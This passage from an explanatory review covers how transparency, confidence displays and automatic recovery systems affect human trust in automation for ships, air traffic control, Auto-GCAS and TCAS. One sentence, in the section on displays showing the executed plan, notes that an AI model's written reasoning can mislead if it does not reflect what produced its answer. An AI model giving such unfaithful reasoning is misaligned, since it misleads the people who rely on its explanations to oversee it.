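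Explanations don't make up for poor decisions either. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reported preliminary findings from air traffic controllers who watched software agents direct simulated traffic. The controllers needed to see how the agents made decisions before trusting them, but their trust also depended on whether the agents' actions were professionally competent.

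### A confidence number or a stated limit

Experiments on using confidence numbers to tell people when to be careful have been discouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared students who saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident with students who saw no label. The researchers explained that the labels meant 90% and 60%. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, workload or trust.

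The students did use the confidence labels. They accepted 91% of right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident, but they rejected only 64% of wrong advice at high confidence, compared with 74% at the lower level. In signal detection terms, the labels shifted the students' threshold for accepting advice without improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. The same paper describes an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which a changing confidence display reduced overreliance, but many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

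Pharmer and colleagues tested showing the aid's confidence as a percentage in the ship task with 56 other students. The percentage ranged from 65% to 80% and was lower when the aid was more likely to be wrong. Students who saw it followed 75% of recommendations to turn, and those who didn't followed 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The narrow range may have made the number easy to ignore.

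When a system states its limits, the supervisor knows what to check. If she reads "assumes the ferry keeps 12 knots", she can watch the ferry's speed, but she can't tell from "72% confident" why the system is unsure. In two studies of uncrewed aircraft included in the 2022 review, operators had better situation awareness and a lower workload when they had information about what an aircraft could still do for itself, such as follow its flight path while they controlled altitude and speed. These studies didn't compare stated limits with confidence numbers, so the case for limits is mainly that they help the supervisor decide what to do next. A designer can show both, as long as the number is accurate and varies enough to be useful.

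### Always visible or on demand

More information needn't slow people down. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people reached correct decisions in an average of 13.5 seconds with the fuller display, compared with 18.0 seconds with a less detailed one, and reported slightly less workload. The most likely reason is that the fuller display, unlike the extra words in the robot's messages, saved people effort by laying out calculations they would otherwise have had to make themselves.

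*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* notes that SAT displays have increased workload and delayed decisions under some conditions. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends matching the amount of detail to the task and to the person's understanding, since people who know a task well can often predict what an agent will do from its visible actions. Predicting from visible actions works less well for ships, because they respond slowly to steering and a supervisor could wait a long time to see a turn.

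The ferry's display should always show the planned track, the main risk and who has control. It can leave out the full list of detected objects and the sensor details until she asks for them. But if a sensor fails or an assumption behind the plan stops being true, the display should show this next to the plan at once, because she won't ask about a failure she has no reason to suspect. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver did show that it had lost its satellite signal, but on a separate small screen.

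Telling people to look harder is no substitute for a more transparent display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose reliance was inappropriate received a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't improve their accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examines 100 studies on autonomous ships and proposes letting software choose what to explain, and when, based on estimates of the operator's state. This could reduce clutter when the operator is busy. But it would also make a missing warning ambiguous, since it might mean that there is no problem or that the software withheld the warning because the operator seemed too busy to see it.

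Van de Merwe adds that transparency has little effect if a person has no means of control. Showing the supervisor that the gap may shrink to 0.2 nautical miles is of little use if she can't order a wider turn.

### The display must show the plan the system will execute

All of these choices depend on the display showing the plan that the system will actually carry out. Suppose the screen draws its track from the route planner, but a separate safety function can change the steering commands. The supervisor sees a turn to starboard and approves it, but the safety function cancels the turn. She would have been better off with no track, because she would have been aware that she didn't know what the ship would do.

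A track can also be out of date. If the ferry slows and the system makes a new plan, the screen must remove or update the old track at once and make the change clear to the supervisor. The safest design draws the track from the same data as the steering commands, shows when it was last updated and removes it if the connection fails. Engineers can check this by recording every displayed track and change of plan, then comparing them with the commands that reached the rudder.

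The same condition applies to reasons. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display included graphs of what the aid had taken into account. When the aid missed a relevant condition, the graph lacked the symbol for it, and when the aid miscalculated, the graph showed the wrong number. If the researchers had instead drawn the graphs from the correct list of conditions, the explanation would have looked sound even when the advice was wrong. An AI model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way if it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

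People don't reliably notice when a display is inaccurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants used displayed information, which was sometimes wrong, to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions. Extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, but the recommendation also made them worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. An autonomous ship's display nearly always includes a planned track, which is in effect a recommendation.

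A track that matches the steering commands perfectly can still misrepresent the real situation, as the map on the *Royal Majesty* did. The supervisor therefore also needs to know whether the position and sensor data behind the plan are still reliable.

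## Helping supervisors accept or reject avoidance manoeuvres

A supervisor who can see the system's real plan still has to decide whether to accept it. In the ferry encounter she has 20 minutes before the two courses meet, which is enough to read the system's reasons, compare them with the radar picture and order a different turn. Researchers have put people in this position on simulated ships' bridges, at dispatchers' desks and in air traffic control. Few of the experiments measured both whether people accepted right and wrong advice and how far apart the vessels or aircraft passed.

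### Understanding a plan without having to judge it

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 34 navigators had to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

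More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness. Complex traffic generally reduced it, but transparency offset this for comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do when the display included its reasoning. The delay matters little 20 minutes before a crossing but could be serious if a nearby vessel turns without warning, and the researchers advise care in time-critical uses.

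The navigators had to interpret the system's decisions but did not have to accept or reject them. The researchers varied the traffic and the display, but did not vary how often the system was right. The results therefore apply to understanding, not to acceptance or separation. A supervisor might correctly explain that the system is holding course because it has classed the ferry as the give-way vessel, and still not notice that the classification is wrong.

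Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested transparency layers on students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions, a possible side effect of the layers.

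When a navigator leaves a plan alone, she may have checked it and found it sound, or she may have stopped making her own plans because the screen already has one. The two look the same until the system is wrong and leaving the plan alone is a mistake. People's preferences don't show whether they are still checking, since a clear picture of the future is pleasant to use whether or not it makes them less careful.

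### Steering with an adviser that is sometimes wrong

Pharmer and colleagues included wrong advice in their experiments. In both experiments, psychology students worked online for about 45 minutes, steering a simulated ship past one other vessel at a time. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the scene and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees, and could not change the ship's speed or correct the turn afterwards. Students saw a score after every encounter, so they could learn from experience how good the advice was.

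Caskade gave each turn three penalties of up to 1 each, for a close pass, for straying from the original course and for breaking the collision regulations. It recommended the turn with the smaller total. If a left turn scored 0.2, 0.3 and 1 (total 1.5) and a right turn scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0 (total 1.7), Caskade would recommend turning left, even though that would break the regulations. "Wrong" advice recommended the turn with the larger total.

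The first experiment tested an explanation given in advance, using a 2020 study as the comparison. The second tested confidence figures, and all the students in it also had a similar explanation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg had already published the null result for confidence figures in 2022. The 2025 paper adds an analysis of difficulty, so the two publications count as one experiment on confidence figures.

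The table gives the average acceptance rates and two measures calculated from them, d′ and c. d′ measures how well students told right advice from wrong, and c measures how much they leaned towards accepting advice, with more negative values meaning they were more willing.

| Version of the task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, aid ignored the regulations | 66% | 85% | −0.62 | −0.72 |
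| Experiment 1, students told about the regulations | 72% | 68% | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| Experiment 2, no confidence shown | 74.5% | 51.3% | 0.63 | −0.35 |
| Experiment 2, confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% | 0.44 | −0.49 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that changing the aid and explaining it helped students only a little. Students followed wrong advice more often than right advice before the changes, and could barely tell the two apart after them. However, the difference in the first experiment (72% for wrong advice and 68% for right advice) was not statistically significant, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

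The comparison with the 2020 study is also less reliable than it appears. The main evidence for the explanation was that acceptance of correct left-turn advice rose from 48% to 61%. But the paper's introduction gives the 2020 acceptance rate for left-turn advice as 63%, and if that is the right baseline, acceptance did not rise.

The confidence display did not help students tell right advice from wrong. Students who saw it accepted slightly more right advice and about 9 percentage points more wrong advice. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second is too uncertain to count as evidence of no effect. The standard errors are compatible with anything from about 7 points less acceptance of wrong advice to 26 points more, and an increase that large would be dangerous.

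The confidence figure was also a poor guide to how often Caskade was right. On the nine easy encounters, Caskade was always right but showed a confidence of only 75–80%, so a student who took the figure literally would have trusted the advice too little. On the twelve hardest, it was right 59% of the time but showed 65–69%, which would have led the student to trust it too much.

Students already adjusted to difficulty, accepting 81% of recommendations on easy encounters, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones across both groups. The researchers had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. They suggest that students instead learned from the scores that Caskade did badly on such problems and began to trust it less. Acceptance also fell from moderate to hard encounters when the analysis covered only correct advice, so some of this extra caution was misplaced.

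### Matching acceptance to reliability

Pharmer and colleagues wanted acceptance to rise towards Caskade's reliability, which was 87.5% for turns in the first experiment. Matching the two percentages is the wrong goal for someone who can't tell good advice from bad, even though it sounds like calibration.

Suppose 87.5% of the recommendations are right, and a student accepts 87.5% of them at random and turns the opposite way the rest of the time. She will be right about 78% of the time, by accepting right advice (0.875 × 0.875) or rejecting wrong advice (0.125 × 0.125). If she accepted everything, she would be right 87.5% of the time. Rejecting some advice helps only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

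If we count accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice as good choices, the students made about 21 or 22 good choices out of 32 in each version of the 2025 experiments. Accepting everything would have given 28 in the first experiment and 24 in the second. By Caskade's scoring, the students would therefore have gained by accepting more advice, but they would have gained more by learning to spot wrong advice. Their trust ratings only roughly predicted how much advice they accepted. The correlation between trust and acceptance was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% to 45% of the differences in acceptance.

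### Passing distance is not the same as a good decision

Accepting automated advice at sea is useful if it keeps ships apart. In the first experiment, students who followed Caskade's advice to turn when it was correct passed the other vessel at an average distance of 60.7 pixels on the screen, compared with 32.1 for those who rejected it. Rejecting correct advice made more difference for right turns, where the distance fell from 63.2 pixels to 24.3, than for left turns, where it fell from 50.9 to 42.7.

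In the second experiment, students apparently did worse when they rejected Caskade's wrong advice. They passed at about 21 pixels when they rejected it and about 56 to 58 when they followed it. The students may have replaced a poor turn with a worse one, or Caskade's combined penalty may have labelled some turns wrong even though they left plenty of room. The figures need some caution because the acceptance rates reported beside them don't agree with the overall rate in the text. But if wrong advice often led to a wide pass, rejecting it was not necessarily safer, and d′ measures agreement with the aid's scoring more than safety.

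A larger distance can also reflect a bad decision. In the first experiment, students who turned despite correct advice to stay on course passed at 68.9 pixels, more than twice the 32.9 of those who followed the advice. An unnecessary turn delays a real ship and can confuse other vessels that expect it to hold its course, so scoring a trial on separation alone will reward overcautious steering.

It is also unclear whether the explanation in the first experiment improved safety. The paper reports safer passes than in the 2020 study when discussing that experiment, but equivalent distances in its general discussion. It plausibly attributes the equivalence to Caskade being only slightly better than an unaided person, so that following it more often could not help much.

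### Liking advice that confirms the plan

Navigators have welcomed this kind of advice, mainly when it matched their own judgement. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested a system developed by the marine manufacturer Wärtsilä with 19 Swedish navigators. Seven were final-year students, and the rest included ships' officers, pilots and instructors. Each took part in three simulated encounters of about 25 minutes, some with the system and some without, while two other participants navigated nearby ships from their own bridges.

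The system suggested changes of course or speed, and a "play ahead" function showed how the encounter would unfold. The researchers set it to look 20 to 24 minutes ahead for passes closer than half a nautical mile. It assumed the other ships would keep their course and speed. The navigators valued the play-ahead view most, because it did calculations that are hard to do in one's head. One navigator described the system as a "buddy" that confirmed his decision.

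Navigators tended to criticise the system sharply and stop using it when a suggestion conflicted with their plan early in an encounter. When the first suggestions matched their plan, they were more tolerant of later ones that didn't, so early agreement seemed to build trust. Agreement is likely in an easy encounter because the navigator and the system are both applying the same collision regulations. It is weak evidence of how well the system will perform in a crowded strait, where its assumption that every other vessel will hold course is more likely to fail.

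The evidence comes from group interviews, so it shows what the navigators thought of the system, not whether they accepted its suggestions at the right times or passed other ships more safely. None of them had a negative attitude to decision support beforehand. The weather was calm, visibility was good and there were only three ships. Several still called the system a black box and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. Some also wanted ships to exchange their planned routes, so that the system would have to make fewer assumptions.

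The students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments had a similar preference. They accepted 82% of correct advice to turn right, which agreed with the rule they had all been taught, and 61% of correct advice to turn left. Experienced people also have personal ways of solving a problem, and these matter most when several solutions are safe.

### Would controllers accept their own solutions?

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to separate two aircraft. One controller might turn the rear aircraft behind the other, while a colleague might turn the front one. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn used the term *strategic conformance* for the match between an automated aid's way of solving a problem and the individual controller's.

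To test whether controllers are more likely to accept advice that matches their own solutions, researchers first recorded how controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator. The researchers later presented the same conflicts in disguised form, with advice that was either a replay of the controller's own earlier solution or a different but workable solution from a colleague. The controllers thought all the advice came from automation. They accepted the replays more often than the colleagues' solutions, but still rejected about a quarter of the replays.

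A controller may reject a plan without distrusting the machine or having found an error. She might even reject her own solution when an aid proposes it, because her choices vary from day to day, she prefers to make the decision herself, or she doesn't see the point of a plan that comes from someone else. A new aid whose sound advice is rejected a quarter of the time may be doing as well as a perfect copy of its user would. Offering a second safe option might prevent some of those rejections, since a better explanation can't remove ordinary variation in what people prefer.

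These experiments provide evidence about whether controllers accept advice, but little about whether they can tell good advice from bad. Both kinds of advice were workable, so accepting more of it did not mean a controller was better at catching errors. Separation between aircraft did not distinguish the two kinds.

Conformance is a poor substitute for correctness. Suppose a conflict has two possible turns, only one of which is safe. The controller picks the safe turn 80% of the time, the system picks it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of conflicts, and the turn they agree on is safe about 97% of the time, so agreement is good evidence that a turn is safe. They disagree in the other 26%, and the system is right in about 69% of those cases.

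Suppose a controller's own plans are right 80% of the time and the system's advice is right 90% of the time. If she accepts only advice that matches her plan, she always carries out her own plan and is right 80% of the time, as she would be without the system. Accepting all its advice would raise this to 90%. If engineers made the system imitate her perfectly, she would agree with it in every conflict and feel well supported, but she would still be right 80% of the time. Her agreement with the system would not be evidence that its advice was right, because it would repeat her mistakes.

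When several solutions are equally safe, matching the controller's style saves her the effort of understanding an unfamiliar plan. Westin, Borst and Hilburn saw the greatest benefit when an aid is new and people haven't yet learned how it works. A reasonable design would first identify the safe manoeuvres without regard to the controller's habits, then use those habits to choose among them. If the safest manoeuvre is one she wouldn't have thought of, the system should propose it anyway and explain why.

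### Pilots who agreed more and checked less

In the air traffic studies, the solution itself made the advice easier to accept. An experiment on flight diversions instead varied the explanation given for the advice. It used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which NASA was developing for a future with smaller cockpit crews. When an aircraft can't land at its planned airport, the planner recommends another one to a dispatcher on the ground.

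Twelve airline-qualified pilots acted as dispatchers in six time-pressured scenarios, each with several aircraft to divert. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw the planner's recommended airport and runway with basic facts about the weather, the aircraft and the alternatives. The middle level added a rating of the risk, and the highest level added the reasons for that rating. At higher levels of transparency, the pilots trusted the planner more, agreed with its recommendations more often and checked them less. They checked more when the risk was high, regardless of the level of transparency.

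The additional agreement was warranted if the recommendations were good and the explanation let pilots see this quickly. A pilot who reads that a runway is long enough and the crosswind is within limits has less need to look up those facts, and can spend the time on the other aircraft she has to land. The pilots also checked more when the risk was high, which suggests they were weighing the consequences of a mistake.

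But the experiment counted how often pilots agreed with the planner, and agreeing is a mistake when the recommendation is bad. In some scenarios every available airport was risky, but the planner made no error because it recommended the best of them. Showing that less checking was safe would have required recommendations with errors that a check could reveal, and a count of how many the pilots caught at each level. The experiment also did not test keeping aircraft apart, because the pilots were only choosing airports.

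The same planner produced the recommendation, the risk rating and the explanation. If it used an outdated weather report, all three could be wrong but consistent with each other. A supervisor who read the explanation instead of making an independent check would then be relying on the same error.

Higher agreement between pilots and the planner can accompany better or worse outcomes. Suppose the planner picks an unsuitable airport for 2 aircraft in every 100, and a pilot's own check would catch half of those. If pilots stop checking, one more aircraft in every 100 goes to an unsuitable airport. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if the time saved prevents at least as much harm elsewhere, for instance by getting an aircraft that is short of fuel down sooner.

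### Why disclosure helps in some cases and only persuades in others

Pooled results also show that transparency improves decisions but increases dependence on automation. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports separate figures from Sargent and Wickens's 2023 meta-analysis for routine work and for recovery after automation fails. In routine work, transparency raised dependence by 0.22 standard deviations and cut errors by 1.02, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. After failures, it raised dependence by 0.92 and cut errors by only 0.44. Transparency still reduced errors when the automation failed, so it was not making people follow blindly, but it increased dependence most when depending on the automation was riskiest.

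Part of the explanation is whether people can see evidence of an error. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether a school should close because of snow, using an automated forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, the errors came from the unpredictability of weather, so the data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the errors came from miscalculation, which the raw data could expose. A ship's system can make both kinds of error. A display of sensor data can reveal that the software has miscalculated the ferry's speed, but it can't reveal that the ferry's captain is about to slow down.

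The ship experiments offer some support for this. Students were better at telling right advice from wrong in Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment than in their first (a d′ of 0.63 without confidence figures, against 0.12). In the second, the aid made its errors on the harder encounters, where the students could see that the choice was close. But the aid was also wrong twice as often, which gave them more errors to learn from, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement.

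Showing evidence of an error doesn't help if supervisors don't look for it. The graphs in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* exposed the aid's errors, but people who saw them rejected wrong advice hardly more often than people who didn't. A recommendation may discourage people from looking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, people scrutinised additional information more when the display didn't also include a recommendation. However, removing the recommendation doesn't solve the problem, because the information didn't help without one.

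Reliability is another possible explanation, since transparency can help more when there are more errors to catch. Short found a trend towards transparency helping most at the lower reliability. Short also describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy when the adviser was right 65% of the time but not when it was right 90% of the time. Two other studies found that the effect of transparency did not depend on reliability, so this relationship is plausible but not established. If it holds, laboratory results with advisers that are right 70% or 75% of the time will overstate how much a display can help someone supervising a ship's system that is almost always right.

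Expertise might also explain why some results were good and others bad, but these experiments can't test that. The ship experiments that measured acceptance of right and wrong advice used students. The professional navigators interpreted plans or gave interviews, and the pilots' agreement was not measured against known planner errors. Professionals know more about what a sound manoeuvre looks like, which should help them reject bad advice, but their stronger habits could also make them reject good advice.

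For the supervisor watching the ferry, the most promising disclosures are those she can check independently of the system, such as the ferry speed that the plan assumes. Since she has 20 minutes, the system could also prompt her to mark the turn she would make before it shows its own. If the turns differed, she and the system would both recheck the evidence. Agreement would support the plan, because she would have chosen her turn without seeing the system's. The delay would have to be short, and no one has shown in these ship trials that the method works. It would also be useless in an emergency, when a system may have to act before anyone has time to form a plan.

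## Gaining acceptance for systems that act at the last moment

A supervisor with 20 minutes before a crossing can check a plan against the evidence, but a fighter pilot diving towards a hillside may have less than two seconds and may be unconscious. An automatic system can help her then only if she chose earlier to leave it switched on.

The main example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in September 2014. It is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 75%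 of F-16 pilot deaths.

### Predicting the crash and flying the aircraft up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the flight path, and builds a profile of the nearby ground that accounts for the current manoeuvre. It then compares the path with the profile, using a model of how the aircraft would recover if it pulled up hard. When any further delay would make the recovery unsafe, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It hands control back as soon as the danger has passed.

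The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Putting collision avoidance last can prevent more collisions, because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of ground collisions, but pilots find it so annoying that they turn it off on one flight in ten. If those flights are as dangerous as the rest, it prevents only about 88%. A version that could prevent 95% and that pilots always leave on would prevent more.

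### Why a warning would come too early

A *nuisance activation* is one that the pilot considers unnecessary or too early. To find out what pilots consider too early, the developers had them fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety at that moment. The tests showed that a recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. The developers called this margin the *nuisance budget*.

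Earlier attempts had set the margin as a height above the ground. But in 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second drops 75 metres, and one descending at 200 metres per second drops 300. With a fixed height that suits the slower descent, the system would act too late in the faster one.

The budget also rules out relying on a warning. Even a pilot fully aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning would come at least half a second too early for pilots not to find it a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that the recovery has to be automatic. The pilots in these tests flew fighters, which often fly close to the ground on purpose, so an airline crew might well welcome an earlier warning.

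The same 1.5 seconds limits how uncertain the system can be. To allow for errors in its map, sensors and model of the recovery, it has to pull up slightly early. If those errors required a margin of 2 seconds, the designers would have to either annoy pilots by pulling up too early or accept that the aircraft would sometimes hit the ground.

### What the test pilots trusted and feared

Before the system entered service, Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, analysed the same project and found that trust came mainly from the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have.

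They also liked the manoeuvre because their training had taught them the same wings-level pull-up at 5 g. Air traffic controllers likewise accepted advice more readily when it matched their own solutions. Matching the pilot's own solution is easier to justify here, because a pilot about to hit the ground has few safe options and the test pilots had already judged this manoeuvre sound.

Experience with the system mattered too. Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's capability, first when they encountered it and again after flying with it. Most began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the line of perfect calibration. The pilots estimated both trust and capability themselves, so the graph shows only that they considered their trust well calibrated.

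Stories among pilots could undo some of this. One rumour held that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft didn't have it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did. Some of them also thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves, which could lead to disuse.

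The most contested feature was a display of the system's intent. Two arrowheads, or *chevrons*, appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display when the system detects a possible collision. They move towards each other and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. They help the pilot anticipate the recovery, or pull up herself before the system acts. But a pilot could also use them to judge how low she can safely fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use generally wanted them on.

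Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. A pilot in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* described flying more conservatively in aircraft that couldn't recover from a spin. These few personal accounts make it plausible that a safety system leads some people to take more risks. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons. Until someone runs it, the evidence against the chevrons is mainly test pilots' opinions.

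### What operational pilots reported

The test pilots had helped to develop the system, which may have made them more favourable to it. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally received the system well, and the researchers judged their trust appropriate. That trust depended partly on healthy scepticism and on the system's record, including news of lives saved. Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software.

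Pilots said activations did not damage their reputation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This is encouraging, because Koltai and colleagues had found that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need such a system. The field study also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations, so the test pilots' concern still applied once the system was in service.

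In a separate online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, trust in the system was linked to human factors, what pilots had learned about it and their situation. Only about 12% (roughly 17 pilots) said they had experienced an activation. Most of the others must have formed their opinions from training, colleagues or uneventful flights, so early briefings and stories probably had a large influence. The survey can't show which of these factors caused pilots to trust the system.

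*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) also used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, quite possibly the same one. How useful pilots found the system was strongly related to their use of it, but only moderately related to how easy they found it to use. This suggests that evidence of rescues increases acceptance more than a simpler interface does, though pilots who already use the system may also be more inclined to call it useful.

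### Twelve pilots, or thirteen

The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the latest Air Force count in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave a higher total of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

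Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves by the software, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

The rescues are evidence for automatic recovery but provide little evidence about transparency. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up, and the student then woke and pulled harder. Chevrons can't help an unconscious pilot, so transparency could have contributed only beforehand, by making pilots more willing to leave the system on. The count of rescues doesn't separate flights with chevrons from flights without them, so it can't show whether the chevrons saved anyone or encouraged anyone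 to fly too low.

Trust in the system also can't help a pilot whose aircraft lacks it. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared over the sea after its pilot reported a software anomaly and showed signs of disorientation. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that 139 of Taiwan's F-16Vs had no Auto-GCAS and that the government planned to install it on all of them by 2027. The air force's chief of staff said installation was slow partly because pilots needed extra training.

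### When two aircraft have to avoid each other

Unlike terrain, another aircraft can move, and its pilot may turn the wrong way while trying to avoid a collision. Airliners use the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) to prevent this. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come closest. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

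When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that if one issues an instruction to climb, the other issues an instruction to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the system is designed for them to begin within about five seconds.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height receive their advisories 25 seconds before they would meet. After a five-second reaction, one climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If we ignore the time needed to build up speed, they pass 1,000 feet apart vertically. If one crew does nothing, the gap is 500 feet, and if that crew moves in the same direction as the other aircraft, the gap is zero.

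A pilot can't judge a resolution advisory only by whether her own alternative looks safe, because the advisory relies on the other crew manoeuvring in the opposite direction and she has no time to ask what they are doing. For the same reason, following an instruction from the ground can be worse than doing nothing.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict-warning system and his main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

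Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but kept descending. The controller, unaware of the advisories, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. It also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and no clear, shared rule for which to follow. A better explanation from TCAS might have helped, but the crew would have had to weigh it against the controller's instruction within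 seconds.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew says the conflict is over.

Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 is better at recognising when two aircraft are moving in the same direction because one crew isn't following its advisory, and it can then reverse the other crew's advisory. The European Union required existing airliners to have this version by December 2015.

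Pilots don't always follow TCAS advice, even when the rule is clear. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory described radar recordings from the Boston area in which only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and thought they didn't need to follow the advice. The recordings predate TCAS version 7.1, so they can't be used to estimate how often today's crews comply, but they show that it's risky to design a system around a perfect response.

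### Who can overrule the system

Auto-GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot to respond but lets her override it, which makes sense because a map or sensor could be wrong. However, a disoriented pilot may override a correct recovery because she is convinced it is taking her the wrong way. The override should therefore require a deliberate action that she is unlikely to make while struggling with the controls, and she should practise using it.

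A crew that overrides TCAS also endangers the other aircraft, so the case for limiting exceptions is stronger. Crews may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take priority. These exceptions concern dangers that TCAS can't fully assess. A controller's radar picture doesn't justify a similar exception, because it updates more slowly than TCAS and doesn't show which manoeuvres the two TCAS units have coordinated.

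Designers can also keep the long warning and automate the response. Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory, and European regulators certified it on the A380 in 2009. The pilots still see the advisory and can disconnect the autopilot, but the manoeuvre no longer depends on how quickly they react.

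## Keeping drivers from relying too much on partial automation

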